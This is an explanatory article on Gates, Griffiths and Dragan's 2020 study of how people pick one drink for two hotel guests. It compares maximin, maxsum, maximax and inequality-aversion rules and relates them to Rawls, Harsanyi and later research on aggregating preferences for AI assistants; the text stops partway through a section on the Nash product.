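# How an assistant should help several people at once: the study by Gates, Griffiths and Dragan

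## The question, the drink task and the four rules

An assistant that serves several people must sometimes choose a single action that can't please them all. *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) opens with the examples of a teacher who picks one field trip for a whole class and a household robot that cooks one dinner for a vegan parent and a child who wants only orange food. Whoever chooses has to decide how much of one person's enjoyment to give up for another's. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan studied how people make that decision when they have nothing to gain from it themselves. They reduced the problem to a hotel manager, two guests and a drink, and compared people's choices with four simple rules. The rule that best fitted those choices was to make the worse-off guest as happy as possible.

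### From one person to several

The study came out of both psychology and robotics. Vael Gates was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, where Anca Dragan taught computer science. Gates's adviser was Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist at Princeton. During the doctorate, Gates did some research affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety research centre at Berkeley, according to Stanford HAI's *Vael Gates* (2021). Dragan helped to lead the centre, according to the biography *Anca Dragan*.

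Computer scientists already had a way to learn what one person wants, called inverse reinforcement learning. It infers a person's goals from their behaviour, on the assumption that their actions are at least roughly good ways of achieving those goals. With enough examples of someone's driving, a car can learn how that person likes to be driven. But as Gates and colleagues point out, these methods handled only one person's preferences at a time.

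Dragan had already worked on the problem of helping one person. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) described a game between one robot and one "human or principal", in which the robot receives the same reward as the human but does not know at the start what the human finds rewarding. A principal is a person on whose behalf an assistant acts, as an employee acts for an employer. They mentioned a group of humans with competing objectives only as an interesting extension. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that most research in the area still involved one human and one AI system.

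A robot that serves several principals needs more than accurate knowledge of their preferences. Even if it knows exactly how much everyone in the house likes every possible dinner, it can't decide what to cook without an aggregation rule, meaning a rule that picks one option for a group from the members' individual likings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the case of a single principal "preference matching" and the case of several "preference aggregation". Fickinger and colleagues give two examples of an aggregation rule, adding up everyone's reward and looking only at the smallest reward, and then use the sum for the rest of their paper. That is reasonable, since they were studying how people might game such a system by exaggerating what they want. But a designer who builds in the sum has answered an ethical question, and Gates and colleagues wanted to know what answer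 people would give.

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan applied inverse reinforcement learning to the person doing the helping. Participants could see exactly what each guest liked, and the researchers used each participant's choices to infer the rule that participant was following. They call the result a "ground truth" about what people think is right, but concede that it isn't clear whether decision-makers should copy people's intuitions.

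### One drink, two guests

Gates and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant played a hotel manager who could serve only one of four drinks to the room. The two guests, Archie and Ben, had told the manager how much they enjoyed each drink. The screen showed their answers in a table, called a payoff matrix, with a row for each guest and a column for each drink. Each cell held a number, called a utility, with higher numbers meaning more enjoyment. The participant picked a drink, explained the choice in writing, and went on to the next matrix, where the guests had new names beginning with A and B. There were 20 matrices.

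The set-up leaves out most of what makes such decisions hard in practice. The utilities are given, so nobody has to guess what a guest likes. Neither guest needs the drink, has worked for it or has a history with the manager. Gates and colleagues did this deliberately, to learn what people would want from a leader or an AI system when friendship, spite and past obligations play no part. The manager doesn't get a drink and so has no personal stake in the choice. Many experiments on fairness ask people to split something between themselves and others, and having a stake can distort their idea of what is fair. All the utilities are positive, so the worst outcome for a guest is a drink they like only a little.

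Five groups of 33 to 36 people each saw a slightly different version of the story. In the basic version, the participant was the manager. In three others, the manager was a robot and the participant chose the drink for it to serve; one of these described the guests as friends and another described them as strangers. In the fifth, the participant was one of the two guests and chose the drink without knowing which, a setup called a veil of ignorance.

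The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whose veil hides much more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the people behind Rawls's veil choose principles of justice for a society without knowing anything about their personal characteristics, their social circumstances or their idea of a good life. Participants in the drink task were choosing a drink, and they could read both guests' numbers from the table.

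### Sharing a drink and dividing fruit

The closest earlier experiments asked people to divide things up. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked respondents which division of 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith would be just. Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, asked students in Bonn for the fairest distribution of three to six goods, each of which could go to at most one person. In both experiments, giving an item to one person meant that nobody else could have it. Choosing one shared drink has no such built-in conflict, since Archie's liking for lemonade doesn't reduce Ben's. Gates and colleagues stress this difference and describe the division problems as zero-sum.

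The contrast is real but limited, because only the fruit itself is zero-sum in the fruit problem. In one version, Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 from either. Splitting both kinds of fruit evenly yields a total of 1,200 milligrams, while giving Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados yields 1,800. The total therefore depends on how the fruit is divided, just as the total in the hotel depends on which drink is chosen. In four of the 20 drink matrices, though, every drink had the same total, so any gain for one guest was a loss for the other.

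Gates and colleagues also note that one can describe any division of goods as a single action with consequences for each person, which makes their problem the more general one. The drink task has no goods to divide, so nobody can count who got more items or envy the other person's share. Such envy was one of the things Herreiner and Puppe were testing for.

The wording also differs. Gates and colleagues left the word "fair" out of the prompt because it can lead people to think mainly of equality and helping the needy, whereas asking what society they would like to live in can draw out the trade-off between equality and the benefit to the group. They say their question is about what should be done. But the prompt asked participants which drink they would *like* to serve, or like the robot to serve, which is not quite the same as asking what should be done or what society they would like to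 live in. Outside the veil version, participants still often explained their choices with words such as "fair", "balanced" or "equal".

### The four rules

$U_i(o)$ is the utility that guest $i$ gets from drink $o$. Each rule scores every drink and picks the one with the highest score.

- Maximin scores a drink by the utility of the guest who likes it less: $\min_i U_i(o)$.
- Maxsum, also called the utilitarian sum, adds the guests' utilities together: $\sum_i U_i(o)$.
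- Maximax looks only at the guest who likes the drink more: $\max_i U_i(o)$. This seems unfair at first sight, but Gates and colleagues point out that over many rounds a manager might sensibly please one guest at a time.
- Inequality aversion (IA) multiplies together each guest's share of the total: $\prod_i \frac{U_i(o)}{\sum_k U_k(o)}$.

In the last formula, if one guest's share of the total is $s$, the other's is $1-s$. The product $s(1-s)$ is largest, at one quarter, when the guests enjoy the drink equally, and shrinks towards zero as the shares become more unequal. The size of the total doesn't matter, so a drink worth 1 to each guest gets the same IA score as one worth 8 to each.

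Gates and colleagues explain IA in words as decreasing the difference between the guests' utilities, but the formula measures that difference as a proportion of the total. Herreiner and Puppe, by contrast, use the plain gap, and the two versions can disagree. Take one drink with utilities 1 and 2 and another with utilities 6 and 8. The first has the smaller gap, so it wins under Herreiner and Puppe's definition. Under the 2020 formula the second wins, with 0.245 against 0.222, because 6 and 8 are closer to an even split. (Multiplying the utilities themselves, without dividing by the total, gives yet another rule, the Nash product, which Gates and colleagues did not test.)

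Their example matrix has four cups, and each rule picks a different one. The table shows each cup's raw score under each rule, with a rescaled score in brackets.

| Cup | Guests' utilities | Maximax | Maxsum | Maximin | IA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 4 | 4 (0.33) | 7 (0.47) | 3 (0.60) | 0.245 (1.00) |
| Second | 5 and 8 | 8 (0.67) | 13 (0.87) | 5 (1.00) | 0.237 (0.97) |
| Third | 4 and 11 | 11 (0.92) | 15 (1.00) | 4 (0.80) | 0.196 (0.80) |
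| Fourth | 12 and 2 | 12 (1.00) | 14 (0.93) | 2 (0.40) | 0.122 (0.50) |

Maxsum picks the third cup, with a total of 15. Maximin picks the second, where the less happy guest gets 5. IA picks the first, which the guests like almost equally, though neither likes it much. Maximax picks the fourth because one guest gets 12.

The bracketed numbers come from dividing each score by the best score that any cup in the same matrix reaches under the same rule:

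$$\hat F(o) = \frac{F(o)}{\max_{o'} F(o')}$$

Without a step like this, the rules would be on very different scales, since totals run up to 16 and IA never exceeds 0.25. After it, the best cup under any rule scores 1, and the other cups' scores show how much a chooser gives up under that rule by picking them. Gates and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the step hides whether the stakes in a matrix were high or low. For example, a drink that leaves the worse-off guest with 1 when 2 was possible scores 0.5 on maximin, and so does a drink that leaves that guest with 4 when 8 was possible.

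### Why the rules are hard to tell apart

The second cup is the best choice under maximin, but it also scores 0.97 on IA. Someone who chooses it may want to help the worse-off guest, or may care about equality and not mind falling three per cent short. Similarly, the third and fourth cups score almost the same as each other under both maxsum and maximax. A single choice is therefore weak evidence for any one rule, and much of the work in the study went into picking matrices that would help tell the rules apart.

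Gates and colleagues generated matrices at random and threw out those that broke certain conditions. The two guests' utilities for a drink had to add up to between 2 and 16, which kept the arithmetic easy. No drink could appear twice in a matrix, even with the guests swapped. No drink could be worse than another under all four rules, because hardly anyone would pick it and the researchers would learn nothing. No two matrices could share more than two drinks.

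The 20 matrices that the participants saw fell into four classes. In four of them, as in the example, each drink was the best under a different rule. In another four, every drink had the same total, so all the drinks tied under maxsum. In four more, the worse-off guest's utility was the same for every drink, so they all tied under maximin. The remaining eight were random. Gates and colleagues could not build matching classes for maximax and IA without breaking their own conditions, presumably because such matrices pose hardly any dilemma. If the happier guest gets 8 from every drink, then the drink that is best for the other guest also has the largest total and the most equal split.

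When two guests' total utility is fixed, raising the lower utility reduces the higher one and narrows the gap between them. Maximin and IA therefore rank the drinks in the same order, so those four matrices can't distinguish between the two rules.

If the lower utility is fixed instead, maxsum and maximax rank the drinks in the same order, and IA ranks them in the reverse order. This second case is a strict test of how much people care about equality for its own sake. For example, IA ranks a drink with utilities 4 and 5 above one with utilities 4 and 11, even though the second drink would give one guest 6 more points of enjoyment and leave the other no worse off.

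The same pattern held when Gates and colleagues computed the correlations over every drink in every matrix. Drinks that did well on maximin tended to do well on IA, drinks that did well on maxsum tended to do well on maximax, and drinks that did well on one pair tended to do worse on the other. Gates and colleagues also designed the trade-offs to be close. Their example is 4 and 8 against 5 and 5, where maxsum favours the first, maximin favours the second, and a sensible person could choose either. So they collected 20 answers from each person and estimated how much weight that person gave to all four rules at once, rather than inferring a rule from any one answer.

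## The case for putting the worse-off person first

Maximin is famous in large part because of Rawls, who argued that a just society lets some people have more only when this also helps those who have least. His argument is about what people should agree to, whereas the drink experiments support maximin with evidence of what people choose when shown a table of numbers.

### Rawls's argument

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagines people who must agree on the basic rules of their society from behind the veil of ignorance. They begin with equality, because nobody can reasonably expect more than an equal share and nobody has a reason to accept less. But some inequalities might make everyone better off, and people who aren't moved by envy have no reason to refuse those. Since everyone started out equal, the people who gain least have what Rawls calls a "veto", so those who gain more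 must be able to justify their larger gains to them.

Rawls calls the result the difference principle, and ranks it below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he gives the example of entrepreneurs, who start out with better prospects than unskilled labourers. The principle allows this inequality only if reducing it would leave the labourers even worse off.

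The four cups in the example table show how the same reasoning could lead to maximin. Suppose Archie and Ben start from the first cup, which is the most equal option and gives them 3 and 4. Ben would refuse the fourth cup (12 and 2) because it would make him worse off. Both prefer the second cup (5 and 8) and the third (4 and 11) to the first. Archie gains less than Ben from either, and he prefers the second, so the second cup is chosen, although the third has the larger total.

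Rawls writes that his principles are for the basic institutions of a society and don't cover someone handing out goods to particular people they know. He adds that common-sense intuitions about such cases may be a poor guide to how a society should work. So the drinks people choose for Archie and Ben can neither confirm nor refute his theory. A hotel manager can still borrow the idea that the person who ends up worst off most deserves a justification.

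Rawls also uses the word "maximin" for a rule about risk, under which a person who doesn't know what will happen chooses the option with the best worst outcome. In his example, one decision could lose \$700, another could lose \$800, and a third gains at least \$500. A person following the rule picks the third, even though the other two could bring larger gains. Rawls concedes that this is usually a bad way to make uncertain choices. It becomes plausible when the person can't estimate the probabilities, cares little about getting more than the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. He thinks people choosing principles for a whole society are in that position. But a manager choosing a drink knows from the table exactly what each guest will get, and the worst outcome is a drink that somebody likes only a little, so the argument for the rule doesn't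 apply to her.

Maximin as a rule of fairness doesn't depend on maximin as a rule about risk. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls them "two very different things" and gives reasons for the fairness rule that don't rely on the rule about risk. The experiments with an uninvolved manager are about fairness in this sense, since the manager isn't risking their own drink.

Rawls himself raises a well-known objection to maximin. If only the worst-off count, then whether the rich may gain a billion dollars can depend on whether the poor gain or lose a penny. He answers that such cases don't come up in a society that also protects equal liberty and fair opportunity, where the gains of the better-off tend to come with real gains for others. That may be a good answer for institutions, but it doesn't help the hotel manager, because a drink table could list one drink at 4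 and 80 and another at 5 and 5. Under maximin, the manager would have to choose the second drink, which seems absurd. Gates and colleagues capped the total for any one drink at 16, so even when they later showed participants the sums of two or three drinks, no choice was as extreme as this. They suggest making the trade-offs gradually more extreme in a future study to find out where people change their minds.

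### How the model infers a rule from choices

To work out which rule each participant was following, Gates and colleagues used a maximum entropy model. The method comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which used it to learn what Pittsburgh taxi drivers cared about from the routes they took. Many different sets of preferences can explain the same routes, so the method matches the average features of the routes drivers chose, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and assumes as little else as possible. The resulting formula makes better options exponentially more probable.

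In the drink task, the features are the four rescaled scores of each drink, $\hat F(o)$. A participant has four weights, $\theta$, one for each rule. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up gives the drink's overall value, $\theta \cdot \hat F(o)$, and the probability of choosing it is

$$P(o \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot \hat F(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\theta \cdot \hat F(o')}}$$

For each participant, a computer searched for the weights that made that person's 20 choices most probable. Gates and colleagues required the weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1 so that they could compare the rules.

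That last requirement has a surprising effect. Take a participant with a weight of 1 on maximin and 0 on everything else, and put the four example cups into the formula:

| Cup | Rescaled maximin score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (3 and 4) | 0.60 | 1.82 | 22% |
| Second (5 and 8) | 1.00 | 2.72 | 33% |
| Third (4 and 11) | 0.80 | 2.23 | 27% |
| Fourth (12 and 2) | 0.40 | 1.49 | 18% |

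Someone who followed maximin would take the second cup every time, but the model gives it a probability of only 33%. Other weights would not raise that probability much. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1, so the best drink can be at most $e$ (about 2.72) times as probable as any other. With four drinks, that keeps every probability below 48%. The original method has no such limit, and a maximin weight of 10 would give the second cup a probability of about 86%.

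The model fixes in advance how noisy people's choices are, and assumes that they are very noisy. This also pushes the fitted weights towards 0 or 1. If a person's choices fit maximin very well, the natural way to make those choices more probable is to increase the maximin weight. Because the weights must add up to 1, this takes weight away from the other rules, even if the person cares about them a little. Someone who saw the example table many times and always took the second cup would get a maximin weight of 1, and so would someone who took it half the time and split the other half evenly among the remaining cups.

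All this follows from the formula, but Gates and colleagues don't claim it. It matters because a maximin weight of 1 is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that everyone followed maximin, or that people would give up any amount of total enjoyment to help the worse-off guest slightly. When the researchers treated all the choices in a group as if one person had made them, maximin got a weight of 1 in each of the four groups with an uninvolved chooser. But another rule best described between 17% and 37% of the individual participants in those groups.

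Other researchers handle noise with a separate number, usually written $\beta$, that multiplies the overall value of each option. When $\beta$ is zero, choices are random, and as it grows, people pick the best option more reliably. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), which Dragan co-wrote, points out that leaving $\beta$ out is the same as setting it to 1. In that paper, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found that estimating $\beta$ from data made it easier to learn what people wanted. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes a fixed $\beta$ as the standard approach.

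Gates and colleagues could have estimated $\beta$ fairly easily. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that researchers usually can't estimate it unless they also watch people pursue a goal the researchers already know, because otherwise a more consistent person looks the same as one with stronger preferences. But weights that add up to 1 already fix the strength of the preferences, so $\beta$ could have measured consistency alone.

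Still, the model probably errs in the safer direction, by underestimating how consistent people are. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating people's consistency does much more damage than underestimating it. The ranking of the rules is therefore more trustworthy than the sizes of the weights.

 

### One drink: the first experiment

The first experiment had four groups in which the chooser was not one of the guests. Gates and colleagues had reasons to expect these groups to differ. People might want a robot to be strictly impartial but let a human follow a hunch, or they might worry less about an unequal result between friends, who can make it up to each other later.

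The researchers first checked whether people were following any of the rules. For each rule, they added up the scores of all the drinks a group chose and compared the sum with those from 10,000 simulated groups choosing at random. The z-scores below show how many standard deviations the real sum was above the random average.

| Who serves whom | People | Maximin z | Maxsum z | IA z | Maximax z | Best described by maximin | Prediction accuracy |
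|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager, two guests | 36 | 19.7 | 11.2 | 10.9 | −0.2 | 83% | 72.9% |
| Robot, two guests | 35 | 16.7 | 10.7 | 8.6 | 0.6 | 63% | 66.4% |
| Robot, two friends | 35 | 19.0 | 13.6 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 83% | 71.3% |
| Robot, two strangers | 34 | 14.7 | 9.5 | 7.3 | 0.6 | 71% | 64.6% |

Maximin came first in every group, but people also did far better than chance on maxsum and IA. They may not have cared about all three, since the rules overlap and a person who thinks only about the worse-off guest will often do fairly well on the other two. The maximum entropy model, which compares the rules directly, assigned most participants in every group to maximin.

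The last column is the best evidence that the model captured something real. Gates and colleagues fitted weights to half of the participants on half of the tables, then used the average weights to predict what the other participants chose on the other tables. They were right 65% to 73% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The model's assumption about noise makes no difference here, because the prediction is simply the most probable drink, and multiplying all the weights by ten would leave it unchanged. Using each person's own weights to predict that person's choices raised the accuracy only to between 70% and 75%, so participants seem to have agreed quite widely. (Guessing is a low bar, however. A harder test would be to compare the model with the best single rule other than maximin.)

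It is much less clear whether people want the same thing from a robot as from a human. Gates and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups ($\chi^2 = 6.67$, $p = .88$) and concluded that people's judgments are robust to at least some changes in who is choosing. But the test also included the veil-of-ignorance group, where maximin best described only 48% of participants, and it didn't detect that difference either. The chi-squared test is also an odd fit because it is meant for counts of separate events. The researchers applied it to four sums of scores, and every choice added to all four.

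The groups are too small to settle whether people favor maximin more often when choosing for a human manager than for a robot. Maximin best described 30 of the 36 people (83%) who chose for a human manager and 22 of the 35 (63%) who chose for the basic robot. A rough 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 0 to 40 percentage points, so the results are compatible with no difference or a fairly large one. Combining the three robot groups gives 75 out of 104 (72%), which is closer to the human figure. Maximin was the most common rule for both the human manager and the robot.

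### Several drinks for the same guests

A manager who serves the same guests again can make up for an unequal choice. In the example table, serving the second cup twice gives Archie 10 and Ben 16. Serving the third cup once and the fourth cup once gives Archie $4 + 12 = 16$ and Ben $11 + 2 = 13$. The worse-off guest gets 13 instead of 10, even though each drink on its own is a bad choice under maximin. Gates and colleagues use this example to distinguish a manager who applies maximin to each drink from one who applies it to the whole series.

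The better pair consists of each guest's favourite drink, so the guests are taking turns. It is also the best pair on IA, and its total of 29 is only one short of the highest possible. Serving several drinks can therefore make the rules conflict much less, but it also makes it harder to tell which rule a person has in mind.

In the second experiment, participants saw each table two or three times in a row, with a message saying that the guests had finished their drinks and the manager could serve another. The two-drink group had 24 people and the three-drink group had 21. Participants could scroll ahead to see how many drinks they would serve, and could go back and change their choices. The researchers analysed each drink as a separate decision, and also analysed the whole series as one choice among all the possible combinations (10 for two drinks and 20 for three).

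In the third experiment, the researchers added up the numbers from the two-drink and three-drink series themselves. New groups of 31 and 29 people then made a single choice from six options whose numbers were these totals.

| Task and analysis | Best described by maximin | Prediction accuracy | Accuracy by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drinks, each separately | 58%, then 46% | 47.0% | 25% |
| Two drinks, as one choice | 87% | 39.3% | 10% |
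| Three drinks, each separately | 62%, 38%, then 48% | 45.8% | 25% |
| Three drinks, as one choice | 71% | 10.9% | 5% |
| Sums of two drinks shown | 90% | 71.6% | 16.7% |
| Sums of three drinks shown | 83% | 60.5% | 16.7% |

People seem to have balanced one drink against another. Maximin described the two-drink series much better as a whole than it described either drink alone. The first of the two drinks fitted maxsum best (a z-score of 9.7, against 7.8 for maximin), which makes sense if people began with a drink that one guest loved and planned to please the other guest next. Second drinks also differed from the choices of people who served only one, significantly so for 12 of the 20 tables in the two-drink group and 15 of 20 in the three-drink group. These counts are rough, since Gates and colleagues didn't correct for running so many tests and often based each number on very few people.

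The evidence is weakest for three drinks. Maximin was the best of the four rules for 71% of participants, but it may still describe them badly, since the model predicted the right combination only 10.9% of the time, against 5% by chance. Even when the researchers used each participant's own weights to predict choices the researchers had already seen, the accuracy was 17.6%.

Gates and colleagues suspected that the arithmetic was too hard. Someone who wants to be fair over three drinks has to add up 20 combinations for two guests, and may settle for something that looks about right. The third experiment fits this explanation, since accuracy rose to between 60% and 72% once people could see the sums. But those participants also had only six options, which the researchers had picked partly so that the best option under each rule was among them. They also made a single choice from one table,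 as in the first experiment but with larger numbers, instead of serving a series of drinks. Their answers show that people still favour the worse-off guest when they can see the totals, but don't show that the people serving three drinks were keeping a running total in their heads.

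## The case for the largest total and for the Nash product

In the example table, a manager who follows maximin chooses the second cup, whose total of 13 is only slightly below the best available total of 15. The economist John Harsanyi thought that maximin gives sensible answers only in cases like this, where it hardly differs from the rule he preferred, which is to choose the largest total.

### Harsanyi's reply to Rawls

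In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) first attacked maximin as a rule about risk, arguing that anyone who lived by it could never cross a street. Suppose someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so maximin forbids it, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the job.

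Rawls agrees that maximin is usually a bad way to take risks, so the example doesn't settle much by itself. But Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil of ignorance are taking a risk and should use a rule that works well for risks in general. In his view, they should assume an equal chance of turning out to be anyone and choose whatever gives them the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, links this assumption to Laplace's principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another.

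For a guest who might be either Archie or Ben, the expected utility of a drink is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}U_{A}(o) + \tfrac{1}{2}U_{B}(o)$$

This is half the total, so maxsum always picks the best drink. The third cup averages 7.5 and the second averages 6.5.

Harsanyi also gave examples in which nobody is taking a risk. In one, a society can spend its spare resources either on teaching higher mathematics to a gifted person who longs to learn it, or on training that might help a person with a severe intellectual disability learn to tie their shoelaces. The difference principle requires the training because the second person is worse off, even though the first would gain far more. In a more extreme version, a treatment that helps the worst-off person very slightly is so expensive that other people must go without higher education, and the principle still requires the treatment.

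His other example is weaker. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi thinks the difference principle favours the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. But whoever goes without the drug soon dies. If outcomes were measured by how much longer each patient would live, both options would leave somebody with almost nothing, and maximin would be close to indifferent. Harsanyi also describes a version that breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, and that version would give the drug to the healthier patient.

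Rawls defended maximin by arguing that favouring whoever gains most treats the other person merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that denying people something they have no prior right to isn't using them, and that if it were, maximin would use the person with the greater need in the same way. He conceded that his cases were unusual and that the two theories mostly agree in ordinary life, but he thought only the cases where they disagree could show which is better.

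### Averaging people's priorities

Designers still use the total. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) used a form of it to design a policy for allocating donor hearts. The researchers asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of the whole transplant system, described by six measures such as life years gained per donor and the share of disadvantaged patients who get a heart. An algorithm used about 40 comparisons per person to estimate how much weight that person gave to each measure. The researchers then averaged everyone's weights and trained a policy to score as well as possible under the averaged weights.

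This is maxsum applied to the respondents. If person $i$ has weights $w_i$ and the system produces results $x$, then

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\Big)\cdot x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i \cdot x)$$

so the policy that scores best on the average weights also gives the respondents the largest total utility. In a simulation using US data from 2019, the new policy reached 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, against 66% for the current US policy. But the score comes from the average weights, so it can't tell us whether averaging was the right choice. Zilberstein and colleagues say themselves that it is one of many possible methods.

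The choice of rule could matter here. The average weight on patients who are hard to match for biological reasons was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so at least one respondent must have given those patients about three times the average weight. Under averaging, the others can outvote that person, whereas maximin would select the policy that leaves the least satisfied respondent as satisfied as possible.

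### How much is one point worth?

Gates and colleagues expect that everyone would choose a drink with utilities 4 and 80 over one with 4 and 4. They are probably right, but this choice wouldn't test maximin, because the worse-off guest gets 4 either way. Only someone who cared about equality above all else would choose 4 and 4. Testing maximin requires drinks with different minimums, as in the earlier example of 4 and 80 against 5 and 5.

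The series of trade-offs that Gates and colleagues propose could start with a choice between a drink worth 4 points to one guest and 6 to the other, and a drink worth 5 to each. The 6 would then rise step by step. Under maxsum, the drinks tie at first and the unequal one is better after every increase, while under maximin the equal one is always better. Most people would presumably switch to the unequal drink at some point, which would show how much weight they give the worse-off guest. Someone who switches when the 6 has reached 15, for example, thinks that one point for the worse-off guest is worth about ten for the other.

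The 2020 model can't predict that point because it rescales every rule's scores to run from 0 to 1. Moving from 5 and 5 to 4 and 80 loses 0.2 on maximin, and the gain on maxsum can't exceed 1, however large the second number gets. A model participant with a weight of 0.84 on maximin and 0.16 on maxsum would therefore favour 5 and 5 even if the 80 became 80 million, which is implausible for a real participant.

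There is some evidence that people want a mixture of the two rules. Gates and colleagues cite a study by Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) in which participants behind a veil of ignorance preferred to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

### Who is choosing

The veil weakened support for maximin in the drink task. Maximin best described 48% of the 33 people who chose without knowing which guest they were, compared with about 75% of the 140 people in the four groups with an uninvolved chooser. The difference is probably real, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 8 to 45 percentage points. Maximax best described 27% of the veil group, maxsum 18% and IA 6%. When Gates and colleagues fitted the veil group as if it were one person, maximin got a weight of 0.52 and maxsum 0.48. Its IA score was no better than chance, so the group showed no detectable interest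 in equality.

The written explanations suggest why. Veiled participants wrote less about fairness and more about gifts and gambling. One thought that "one of us might as well be very happy", while another "made the safest choice". For someone who sees the drink as a gamble, maximin is the cautious strategy, maxsum is Harsanyi's, and maximax is for optimists. Participants also disagreed with each other more than in the other groups. Their own weights predicted their choices 78% of the time, but the average weights of half the group predicted the other half's choices only 60% of the time. (The gamble was also free, since nobody's pay depended on the drink. Gates and colleagues suspect that real stakes would have made people more cautious.)

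Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, seem to have found the opposite. They recruited 2,508 people for five studies of a tree-harvesting game. Each participant joined a group of four whose fields ranged from sparse to dense, and chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. The assistant could help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the densest fields. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and the others chose afterward.

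The veil made people more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst-off in four of the five studies. In the first study, the odds of choosing it were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, but that estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 37.6. The two largest studies give better estimates, of 2.6 and 2.2 times.

Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new position and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to lose by it. Of these, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their principle, against 30% of those who had known their position from the start. Veiled participants who had chosen the largest harvest were no more likely than the others to keep to it when they stood to lose by it (29% against 33%), so the veil didn't simply make people stubborn.

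The results of the two experiments are compatible because they compare the veil with different things. Players who know that they have a dense field have a selfish reason to want the largest harvest, which the veil removes. Hotel managers have no personal stake until the veil makes them guests. Support for the worst-off should then be highest among uninvolved choosers, lower behind a veil, and lowest among people who know that they would lose by it. Bosmans and Schokkaert (2004) studied all three kinds of chooser together. According to Gates and colleagues, people's direct judgments differed somewhat from their choices behind a veil, and most from their choices when their own interests were involved.

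This doesn't explain why veiled participants talked about gambling in one experiment and fairness in the other. In the first harvesting study, whether people mentioned fairness explained 51% of the variation in veiled choices, while their attitude to risk explained 6.5%. The difference between the experiments may come from how the tasks were worded. In the fifth study, Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and left only the bar charts. The veil no longer had a significant effect, although the study was about as large as the first. The drink task also showed people numbers and never described anybody as disadvantaged.

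### Needs, tastes and shares

People may also favour the worse-off person more when that person needs something. In the vitamin version of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's fruit problem, the maximin division gives Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith everything else, so that each gets 800 milligrams. Their combined total is 200 milligrams less than the largest possible. Gates and colleagues report that 82% of respondents chose this division.

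Another version replaced the vitamins with tastes. Jones now hated avocados but would pay up to \$1 a pound for grapefruit, and Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either fruit. The ratios were the same as before, but only 28% chose the maximin division, and 35% chose the one with the largest total. Yaari and Bar-Hillel concluded that maximin describes people well only when needs are involved.

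The drink task is about tastes, so on this evidence maximin should have done badly. Gates and colleagues suggest that people may reason differently about dividing fruit than about creating something to share, and that a single question is too blunt to detect a leaning towards maximin. The figures are also hard to compare directly, because the 28% is a share of answers to one question, whereas the 2020 percentages count people whose 20 answers fit maximin better than three other rules. Someone could be counted under maximin in the drink task and still choose the largest total on several tables. Willingness to pay is also an odd measure of enjoyment, and respondents may have felt that Jones's fussiness was his own problem.

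Training in economics may also affect which option people choose. Engelmann and Strobel (2004) asked participants to choose among three options, each with payoffs for three people, including the participant, whose own payoff was the same in every option. According to Gates and colleagues, the maximin and maxsum options were both chosen often, and maxsum was often the more popular. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2006) repeated the study with people from outside economics, who chose the maxsum option far less often. The drink task drew on a broader population than economics students, and Gates and colleagues suggest repeating it with such students to see whether maximin still wins.

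Herreiner and Puppe found a preference for equality that hardly appears in the drink task. In one of their problems, participants chose to leave an item undistributed, giving two people 49 and 48 rather than 49 and 53. In another, they gave three people 45 each when they could have given everyone more (48, 60 and 52). Gates and colleagues think that participants in the first problem may have wanted each person to get the same number of items, and that the arithmetic in the second may have been too hard. The word "fair", which the drink task avoided, may also have influenced participants.

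### A rule between the total and the minimum

The Nash product, which multiplies the guests' utilities together, comes from the theory of bargaining. There it multiplies what each side gains compared with having no agreement. For two guests it combines two of the 2020 rules:

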